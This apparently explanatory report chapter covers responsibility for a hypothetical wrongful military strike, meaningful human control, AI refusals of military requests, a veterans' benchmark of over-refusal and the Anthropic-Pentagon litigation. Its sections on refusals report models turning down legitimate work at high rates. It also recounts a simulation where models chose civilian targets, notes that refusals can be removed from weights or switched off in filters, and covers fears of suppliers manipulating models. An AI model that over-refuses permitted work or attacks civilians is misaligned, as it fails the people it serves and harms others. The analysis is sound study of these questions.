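Responsibility can also be shared, and in the original warehouse case this is the most natural answer. Each of these people or groups could have prevented the deaths: the clerks who did not update the entry, the engineers who left the date off the screen, the officers who bought the software without asking for the date to be shown, the commander, and the approving officer. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome, a difficulty that the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980.

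Each of the five can truthfully say that the families would be alive if any of the others had done better. Hathaway and Khan, whom Bo quotes, describe the same pattern in real strikes. The analyst feels that the commander pushed for an unrealistic casualty estimate, the commander believes that he acted on good information, and both can blame the intelligence file. This excuse is weaker than it sounds, because each person could also have saved the eleven lives alone, and the carelessness of the other four does not reduce anyone's share of the responsibility to a fifth. A better way to distinguish between them is by what each knew and had the power to do. By that standard the commander is most to blame, since only he could have given everyone more time.

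Bo thinks "many hands" understates the difficulty, because the people and the software also influence each other. People choose the training data and the labels, and the software's output then guides what people look at. In the warehouse case, an officer who has seen the tool get hundreds of targets right may have stopped opening recent images as a result.

In practice, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls that person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology. Bo cites Elish's finding that responsibility stayed with pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The reprimand that an Army board recommended after a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant White in 2003 may be a military example.

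The officer who approved a wrongful strike is likely to be blamed for it because his name is on the approval. Singh, in Small Wars Journal, warns that putting the whole burden on the final operator makes that person liable for outcomes they could not realistically predict or prevent. The officer would probably avoid a war crimes conviction but lose his career. Yet he may not have felt very responsible when he approved the strike. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe a "moral buffer" that autonomous weapons create between people and the results of their actions. An officer can therefore feel too little responsibility when approving a strike and still take too much of the blame for it.

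Blaming the person closest to the decision is sometimes right. If the screen had shown the date in red and the officer had ignored it, he would deserve most of his punishment. An inquiry could test whether the officer was at fault by giving ten other competent officers the same file, the same display and four minutes to decide. If nine of them also approve the strike, punishing him will do little to prevent another wrongful strike.

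### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners say the answer is "meaningful human control", often without saying what makes control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offers a definition with two conditions.

The first condition, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The commander's reasons were to destroy fuel and to spare civilians, so the recommendation should have changed when the fuel left and the families arrived. The system failed the tracking condition because the software responded only to the database, and its recommendation stayed the same when the situation in the building changed.

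The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its effects. The officer was responsible for the strike but did not know how the tool handled old entries. The engineers knew this but had no part in the strike. Unless the commander or someone else had both the knowledge and the responsibility, this condition fails as well.

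The warehouse strike was therefore not under meaningful human control, although a human approved it. A well-tested interceptor that fires at missiles by itself might satisfy both conditions. The definition is useful mainly to people who design systems and procedures, because it identifies what to repair. In this case, the software needed fresh images and an officer trained to know its weaknesses. The definition is less useful for deciding whom to punish, and it does not settle whose reasons the system should track when they conflict, for instance when the commander wants speed and the lawyer wants another check.

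### Which kind of gap each actor leaves

In the original case, before the change to a fresh entry and a heating system, someone is to blame at nearly every step. The gaps are in the law and its enforcement.

| Actor | Where the gap lies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officer | Law at the ICC, enforcement at home | Honest carelessness is not a war crime under the Rome Statute, but a court-martial could punish it |
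| Commander | Mainly law | He knowingly set the pace, but no subordinate committed a crime for which he could answer |
| State | Enforcement | It probably broke its duty to verify the target, but the families have no court that can order it to pay |
| Company | Law and enforcement | Its liability depends on the specification, which the families may never see |

A wrongful strike leaves no one morally responsible only if careful people used a well-tested system and it failed in a way nobody could have foreseen.

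## How AI models refuse military requests, and how often

So far, the software in the warehouse case has done whatever the staff asked, but a system that contains a general-purpose language model may not. If an analyst asks how many people sleep in the houses around the warehouse, she might get an estimate, a refusal, a vague paragraph about protecting civilians, or a blank screen. These results can have different causes, and she may have to take each problem to a different person.

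### Where a "no" comes from

Many refusals result from training. Once a model can produce fluent text, its supplier shows it examples of requests with good and bad replies. The supplier then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model tends to give good replies. For some requests, the good reply is to decline. The model generalises from these examples, so it may also decline requests that only resemble them. If it was trained to refuse people who ask how to blow up a building, it may also refuse a planner's question about blast damage to a warehouse.

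A filter is a separate program that reads the request, the reply or both, and stops the exchange if it estimates that the risk is too high. The model may have written a full answer that the analyst never sees.

The organisation that runs the platform can also give the model standing instructions, which the software adds to every request. An army could instruct a model in its supply system to discuss only fuel and spare parts. The model would then probably decline the question about the houses, regardless of how its supplier had trained it.

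The usage policy, being a contract, does not stop a model from replying, so an analyst can break it without noticing.

| Source of the limit | Who controls it | What the analyst sees | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The supplier | A reply that declines or evades | Train the model further or replace it |
| Filter | The supplier or the platform's operator | Often a blank or an error message | Adjust it or switch it off |
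| Operator instructions | The platform's operator | A reply that declines or changes the subject | Edit the text |
| Usage policy | The supplier and the customer | Nothing | Renegotiate the contract |

An analyst often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from an operator's instructions, because both kinds of refusal appear as ordinary text. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove most of its refusals.

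### What Claude Gov can block

Claude Gov is the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for American national security customers. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025. Details of how it works became public through two lawsuits that Anthropic brought in 2026, after the Pentagon excluded the company as a supplier. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Much of the technical detail comes from sworn statements by Anthropic, an interested party, but the government did not dispute it.

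The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov has a weaker second layer. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block the prompt or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. If Claude Gov declined the analyst's question about the houses, the cause would be the model's training or something the platform's operator had added, not this monitor.

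Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was also looser than its commercial one. As of January 2026, it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means and does not directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

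At a May hearing in the other lawsuit, Judge Gregory Katsas asked why Anthropic could not build the ban on autonomous warfare into the model. According to Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach*, the company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that this was not currently possible because the model would need information on whether a human was involved in the decision.

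Suppose targeting software prompts Claude to rank ten buildings by military importance, and Claude puts a warehouse first. The request and the reply are the same whether an officer then reads the list or a program sends the first entry straight to a drone. Claude could treat these cases differently only if somebody told it what happens next, and that person could be mistaken or lying.

Anthropic also cannot quickly make Claude Gov refuse more requests. The deployed model is static, and the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic can only train a new model to replace it. Before a new model enters use, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host it test its replies to prompts that imitate real work.

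The Pentagon worried about what these tests would miss. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said at the May hearing that the department could not rule out Anthropic putting limits into a model "in a way that could be only known in practice", Courthouse News reported. Tests can easily miss rare refusals. If a model declines one legitimate request in 1,000, at random, a test with 500 prompts has a 61% chance of finding no refusals. A staff that sends the model 10,000 legitimate requests a day would get about ten refusals a day. With 3,000 test prompts, the chance of finding none falls to 5%, if the prompts cover the right subjects. The same arithmetic applies to any supplier's model, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

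### Refusals on record

In the clearest documented case, which occurred outside the armed forces, Claude declined some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. One plausible reason is that public-health agencies have to ask about dangerous germs, and suppliers train their models to be cautious on that subject.

The CDC was using the commercial model that Anthropic had set up for the general public, not Claude Gov, and the model wrongly refused unusual but legitimate requests from the agency. Anthropic said that once it learned of the problem, it worked promptly with the government and outside partners to make the model suitable for the CDC's work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent, or that it disliked the solution.

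There is less public evidence on refusals in national security work. The main source is the D.C. Circuit's 25 September opinion in the other lawsuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the opinion, Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on the conservative site PJ Media, says the tasks involved threat assessments, classified documents, and intercepted material describing violence.

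All of this is ordinary intelligence work. An analyst who wants a summary of a phone call in which two men plan a bombing is probably trying to stop them. But the transcript she gives the model may be full of words that, in its training, appeared mostly in requests it should decline.

The opinion also cites Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent certain tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is compatible with Dunbar's answer to Katsas. Anthropic can train a model to decline requests it can recognise from their text, but the text does not show whether a human will approve the strike.

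Some of these refusals may date from before Claude Gov. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that the new Claude Gov models "refuse less" with classified material. This suggests that customers had run into such refusals before. According to the commentary *anthropic vs dow 6 the court rules*, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who gave a sworn statement for Anthropic, said the company had fine-tuned (further trained) its Claude Sonnet model to match the classified environment.

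Anthropic also told the California court that, outside the negotiations over usage limits, its government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Claude could still have declined some of their requests, since a customer can be happy with a tool that occasionally fails. Anthropic depends on such feedback because it can't see the prompts. The Pentagon and the contractors that run its platforms are better placed to count refusals, if they save the replies, and they could publish a rate without revealing the requests.

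According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the D.C. Circuit held that training Claude's restrictions into the model counts as "manipulating" the product. But the California court found a parallel measure against Anthropic unlawful.

### A benchmark written by veterans

The lawsuits show that refusals happen but not how often. In March 2026, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues published *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, which reports what they believe is the first test of this. US Army veterans, mainly one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. They were asked to write realistic and common questions that an AI model might treat as unsafe. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and three military ones.

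To score the replies, a program first searches each one for phrases such as "I can't". If it finds one, a language model acting as judge sorts the reply into one of three groups: refusals on grounds of safety or policy, deflections that give only generalities or change the subject, and statements that the tested model lacks the information. Blank replies form a separate group, and FitzGerald and colleagues presume that filters caused them.

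The table gives results for some of the models as percentages of the 221 questions. It leaves out the third group, which was always below 1%.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
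| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 69.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7 | 33.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Of the 31 public models, 23 refused more than half of the questions, and the median model refused 65%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2%. Deflection, which an analyst may not notice, was less common, but MiniMax M2 deflected 21.3% of the time.

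Tuning a model for military use did not necessarily make it refuse less. EdgeRunner 20B, a military version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused 96.7% of the questions, compared with 97.0% for the original. EdgeRunner Medium, built on a model from the French company Mistral, refused only 33.8%. An army that buys a military model may therefore get most of the refusals of the model it was built on.

A model's refusal rate can also vary greatly with its settings. Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often when it reasoned before replying. Replies also seem to have varied between runs, since a single refusal in 221 questions would be about 0.45%, and the rate of 0.3% is therefore presumably an average.

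Claude 4.5 Sonnet left 12.8% of the questions blank. FitzGerald and colleagues presume that filters caused this. If so, an army could probably remove the blanks without retraining the model. Claude Gov's own monitor can't block anything, so its users should see fewer blanks. The researchers tested commercial versions of Claude, so their figures are not refusal rates for the version the Pentagon used.

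### What the refusal rates measure

The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the 65% refusal rate does not apply to all of a headquarters' requests. If 2% of a staff's requests were of this kind, and the median model refused 65% of those and none of the rest, it would refuse 1.3% of all requests. The true share of such questions would vary a lot between jobs and is probably higher in a targeting cell than in a supply office.

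The veterans and the researchers also decided which questions were legitimate. They know what soldiers ask, but a model has only the text to go on. A bomb-disposal sergeant has good reason to ask how a militia builds roadside bombs, but somebody who wants to build one could ask the same question. A company that serves the general public may reasonably want its model to refuse, though for the sergeant this would still be a false refusal. Many of the results therefore show what happens when soldiers use a product designed for the general public, as the CDC did.

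All the researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes the three military models. They argue that models for the military should never refuse a legitimate question, and their company gains if its competitors' models look unusable. But they also published results that make one of their own models look about as bad as any.

The benchmark's deflection rates may be too low, because a vague reply that contains no phrase such as "I can't" presumably counts as an answer. The benchmark also does not measure whether answers are correct. DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions of any public model, but some of its answers may have been useless or wrong. The models tested were those available by March 2026, and later ones may behave differently.

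### Civilian targets in a simulation

How a model chooses targets is a separate matter from whether it answers soldiers' questions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) studied target choice by having GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 act for countries in a simulated crisis. It ran 90 simulations across three regions of the world. In each, the models picked actions from a set list over several turns.

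Drinkall used four measures. The Civilian Target Rate covers attacks on civilian objects, and the Dual-use Target Rate covers attacks on objects with both civilian and military uses. The other two are the average and highest "simulated non-combatant casualty value" among the attacks that a model chose. This value is a figure for civilian harm adapted from military doctrine.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates ranging from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and had a mean casualty value of 28.4, compared with 0.90 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across the simulations, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

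Unlike a strike on a civilian target, a strike on a dual-use target did not necessarily break the rule of distinction. A power station that supplies both a town and a radar site, for example, can be a lawful target if the attack meets the other legal tests. A high rate of dual-use strikes therefore indicates a tendency to take legal risks, not a number of violations.

GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 dated from 2024, and all three models were ordinary public versions. Drinkall presents the study as a proof of concept and does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The models may also have treated the crisis as fiction, in which attacking a town is part of the story. Because they picked from a list, the results don't show that they would have proposed a civilian target unprompted. But a targeting system might well present such a list, and the one at Minab included a school.

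### Wording and harm

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5, though perhaps not the same version. In the veterans' test, Flash refused 57% of the questions and Pro refused 60%. In the simulations, Gemini 2.5 ordered nearly one attack on a civilian object per crisis. A real attack of that kind could be a war crime, while answering a soldier's question does not by itself kill anyone.

The likely explanation is that refusal depends more on how a request is worded than on how harmful the act is. Some of the best evidence comes from a second set of 1,047 questions, which FitzGerald and colleagues generated with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked the model for legitimate military questions that other models would probably consider unsafe, then used it again to remove any about illegal activities. The same model refused to answer 98.9% of the remaining questions, even though it had written them and classified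 them as legal.

Many of these questions also had no answer. Some contained made-up terms, and one asked for the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without saying which carrier, so a reply could not have revealed anything dangerous about that equipment. Yet gpt-oss-120b gave safety or policy as its reason for refusing, never a lack of information.

Three other models wrote a third set of 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. Command R+, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, refused 81% of the originals but only 30% of the variations. Wording may not explain the whole drop, because the variations also differed in substance and may have been milder.

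The researchers had the same problem when they tried to score replies with a language model alone. It often marked full answers as refusals because the violent subject matter triggered its own safety training, which interfered with the harmless task of sorting replies into groups.

Neither study tested the explanation directly. Researchers could do so by describing one act in both blunt and bureaucratic language, and a harmless and a harmful act in nearly identical words. If wording affects refusals more than the harmfulness of the act does, the refusal rate should differ more within the first pair than within the second.

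If the explanation is right, the requests a model refuses in a targeting system would not always be the most harmful ones. Much of the work there is translating, summarising and sorting, and a request to rank 40 sites by priority need not contain any violent words. A model might comply even if one of the sites is a school. It would be more likely to refuse an analyst who asks bluntly how many children a bomb on the warehouse would kill, although that question might lead someone to call off the strike.

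## Suppliers' limits on military use and the Anthropic litigation

Anthropic says it cannot train Claude to refuse work on autonomous weapons, because the model cannot tell whether a person will approve the attack. The company restricted this use in its contract terms instead. The Pentagon wanted the restriction removed, and in early 2026 the disagreement led to a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products and two lawsuits. Two federal courts have so far reached opposite results in those cases.

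### From a contract to an ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's usage policy already prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

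That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

A contract for all lawful uses already excludes illegal ones, so the two limits mattered only where a use was lawful or its legality was unclear. American policy regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, software could combine millions of records, each of which the government may lawfully hold.

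Amodei set out these views in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, between December and March. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He said Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

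On 9 January 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were still negotiating, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Any exception for Anthropic would then have departed from a rule that applied to all suppliers.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's business partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats implied conflicting views of Anthropic, as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

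Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the terms.

### The ban and the two designations

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

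The formal designations, both dated 3 March, rested on two laws that let the government keep a risky supplier out of its systems. Jones Walker, an American law firm, explains that designations under the two laws are challenged by different routes. Section 3252 of Title 10 is a narrower law for the Pentagon, and its use can be challenged in an ordinary lawsuit. Anthropic challenged that designation, together with the orders of 27 February, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. Section 4713 of Title 41 applies across federal procurement, and challenges to its use go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In its brief to that court, Anthropic (2026) stated that it did not receive one of the documents behind the designation until 19 March.

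Michael had written the Pentagon's justification, a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. In it, he argued that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also complained that Anthropic had used the press to pressure the Pentagon. Two days later, he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

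Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on the merits on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and exceeded its powers under section 3252.

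Lin's finding of retaliation relied largely on the government's own words. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons it had become a greater risk. The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms in private. She was not persuaded, partly because the limits had been in place for two years without the Pentagon raising any such concern.

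She also found no evidence that Anthropic was likely to sabotage Claude. Michael first claimed that the company could alter the model or shut it off during an operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it has no access to a deployed model. The government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version before delivering it. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new version, and that many other suppliers could tamper with theirs.

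The government cited two incidents to support the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic. In one, the Centers for Disease Control had trouble with the commercial model's refusals. In the other, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The record does not show what the executive's concern was, and Michael named no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

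Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a company arguing openly over its contract. She also faulted the procedure. The Pentagon had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained no discussion of any. Its own rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

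Michael's "very close" email is strong evidence against a genuine fear of sabotage, though another possible explanation is that he saw the designation as a way to get better terms. Threatening to buy from another supplier would be ordinary hard bargaining, but the law allows a designation only where it is necessary to protect national security.

Lin ruled for Anthropic in part but rejected its separate claim that the president had no constitutional authority to order the ban. She also stressed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and her ruling does not require it to buy Claude.

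### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and Judge Henderson's dissent

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

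The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic challenged that decision too (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court combined the cases and rejected both challenges on 25 September by two votes to one.

Writing for the majority, Katsas said the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claims of retaliation and unfair process.

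This reasoning does not require Anthropic to intend sabotage or to have access to Claude once the Pentagon is using it. If training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, the supplier's motive does not matter. A model that nobody can alter may still decline a request because of how its supplier trained it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, taking the view that the government cannot use this law to blacklist a company for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", Courthouse News reported.

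Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Congress did not limit this law to adversaries, which supports the majority. But courts often read a general word in light of the specific ones before it. After "sabotage" and "maliciously", "manipulate" suggests something underhand, which supports Henderson.

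Nearly every general-purpose model has restrictions trained into it, and most of those the army veterans tested refused more than half of their questions. If such training is enough, the Pentagon could consider almost any supplier of these models a supply chain risk. Her reading also avoids this awkward consequence. The Pentagon would still have to justify each designation, but the D.C. Circuit gave it a lot of room to do so.

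### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different government actions under different laws, and neither has authority over the other.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Actions reviewed | That designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors | That designation and the June decision to keep it |
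| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get fair process? | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Measures unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Lin's ruling blocks the ban on other agencies using Claude and Hegseth's order that contractors have no dealings with Anthropic. The government had conceded that no law authorised that order. A company that builds missiles can therefore use Claude in its civilian business but not in its missile contract.

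The two courts disagreed about retaliation partly because they reviewed different actions, but not because they applied different statutes, since the constitutional protection of speech applies under both. Trump's and Hegseth's posts were openly hostile, and a court could find them retaliatory but accept a formal exclusion made for other reasons. But Lin also found the formal section 3252 designation retaliatory, and Hegseth made it on the same day as the other designation, so the two courts took different views of much the same dispute.

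A higher court may have to resolve this. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. A rehearing requires a majority vote of the court's active judges. The government's appeal against Lin's March order is before the Ninth Circuit, which had paused the appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

### The Pentagon's case

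In a democracy, elected leaders and the officials who answer to them decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a budget or change the law, but neither has such power over Anthropic's executives. If existing law allows too much surveillance or autonomy in weapons, the Pentagon can argue that Congress should change the law for everyone, and that a supplier should not set its own limits through a contract.

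Suppliers' limits can also be impractical. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If missiles will hit a ship in two minutes, a ten-minute call is useless to a crew that wants software to manage the defence without waiting for approvals. It's unclear whether Anthropic's limit would have covered such a case, but a captain should not have to interpret a supplier's contract during an attack, let alone five contracts if five suppliers each set their own limits.

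The Pentagon's argument about trust also has some force. Lin was right that every supplier could hide something in an opaque model, but a buyer who can't fully inspect a product has to consider the seller's motives as well as its abilities. If two suppliers are equally able to hide something, the Pentagon may reasonably prefer the one that doesn't object to how it will use the model. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

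These are good reasons to buy from another supplier but weaker reasons for a blacklisting, since the Pentagon could have dropped the contract and Amodei had offered to help. Lawfare wrote that "the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor." The government answered that ordinary methods would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors supply. This is a real problem, because Claude reached the Pentagon through such contractors. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict the use of excluded subcontractors. The Pentagon could also have written a ban on Claude into its own contracts.

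### Anthropic's case

A company is generally free to decide what it sells. Anthropic did not try to stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons or buying another model to run them. Hegseth said he had many other vendors. A supplier cannot veto the decisions of a customer who can leave, although leaving takes time and may mean using a worse product.

The maker of a product may also know best where it fails. An engine manufacturer can certify an engine up to a certain temperature without taking over the air force's decisions, and a pilot who exceeds that limit endangers people on the ground. If Claude makes too many mistakes to select human targets without supervision, using it that way could kill civilians and American troops, and Anthropic would have sold a product for a purpose it knew was unsafe.

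Anthropic was also open about its limits. The Pentagon accepted Claude with both limits in place, and the company announced its refusal in advance. A supplier that wanted to sabotage an operation would have done better to sign the new terms and say nothing. Punishing a company that objects openly gives other suppliers a reason to hide their doubts, including safety concerns that the Pentagon would want to hear.

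The argument for suppliers' limits is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Reliability is a technical question, and the Pentagon could test Claude's error rate and publish a standard that a model must meet. If a later model met that standard, Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons would lapse. According to Military Times, the company opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and a more capable model would make that violation worse. Anthropic is entitled to make this political judgement, but knowledge of its model gives it no special authority on the question.

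The freedom to walk away from a supplier also matters less when few companies can build the best models. If three suppliers led the field and all refused the same lawful use, they would in effect be setting policy. According to Hegseth, the Pentagon did not face this problem in 2026.

### What other suppliers accepted, and how to check a limit

The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum made "any lawful use" its standard term, which any new AI contract with OpenAI, Google or xAI should contain. OpenAI won an agreement in June 2025, and Google and xAI won theirs in July, each with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. Hegseth said his other vendors had not raised Anthropic's concerns.

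OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that the press published in March. Amodei runs OpenAI's main rival and had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his opinion is not good evidence of what the layer does. A limit built into the software could work better than a contractual one, because it applies even if the customer breaks the contract. But it could be nearly useless if it checks only the wording of requests.

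The test for any of these terms is what someone would have to see to find out whether the Pentagon was keeping to it.

| Term | What a checker would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | The purpose of each use and the legal advice on it | The Pentagon's own lawyers judge legality first, often in secret |
| No lethal autonomous warfare | A record of what happened between the model's output and the attack | The request to the model can look the same either way |
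| No mass surveillance of Americans | The number and nationality of people searched, across all requests | Each request can look ordinary |
| A safety layer | Test requests and the settings in actual use | It can catch only what it can see |
| Exceptions with the supplier's consent | A log of requests for exceptions and the replies | The supplier may answer too late |

An auditor could check the limit on autonomous warfare by drawing a random sample of strikes that used the model and looking for a human approval before each one. If 1% of strikes had no approval, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the auditor would have to decide whether a click after five seconds counts as approval. If it does, the Pentagon could comply with Anthropic's limit while its officers approved whatever the software recommended.

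To detect mass surveillance, the auditor would have to add up requests that look harmless individually. If 300 analysts each made 200 searches a day, they would make 15 million in a working year of 250 days, which could cover a large part of the population. A usable limit would therefore have to be numerical, for example a cap on the number of Americans whose data a programme may search each month without individual warrants, and the system would have to record whose data it searched.

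Anthropic can't make either check because it doesn't see the Pentagon's requests. Giving Anthropic access would add to the Pentagon's fears about having a supplier inside its operations. An inspector general or another auditor with security clearance could make the checks and report only whether the Pentagon had kept to the terms. They could also check compliance with "any lawful use", currently the term that the fewest outsiders can check.

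## The arguments for and against refusal by AI systems

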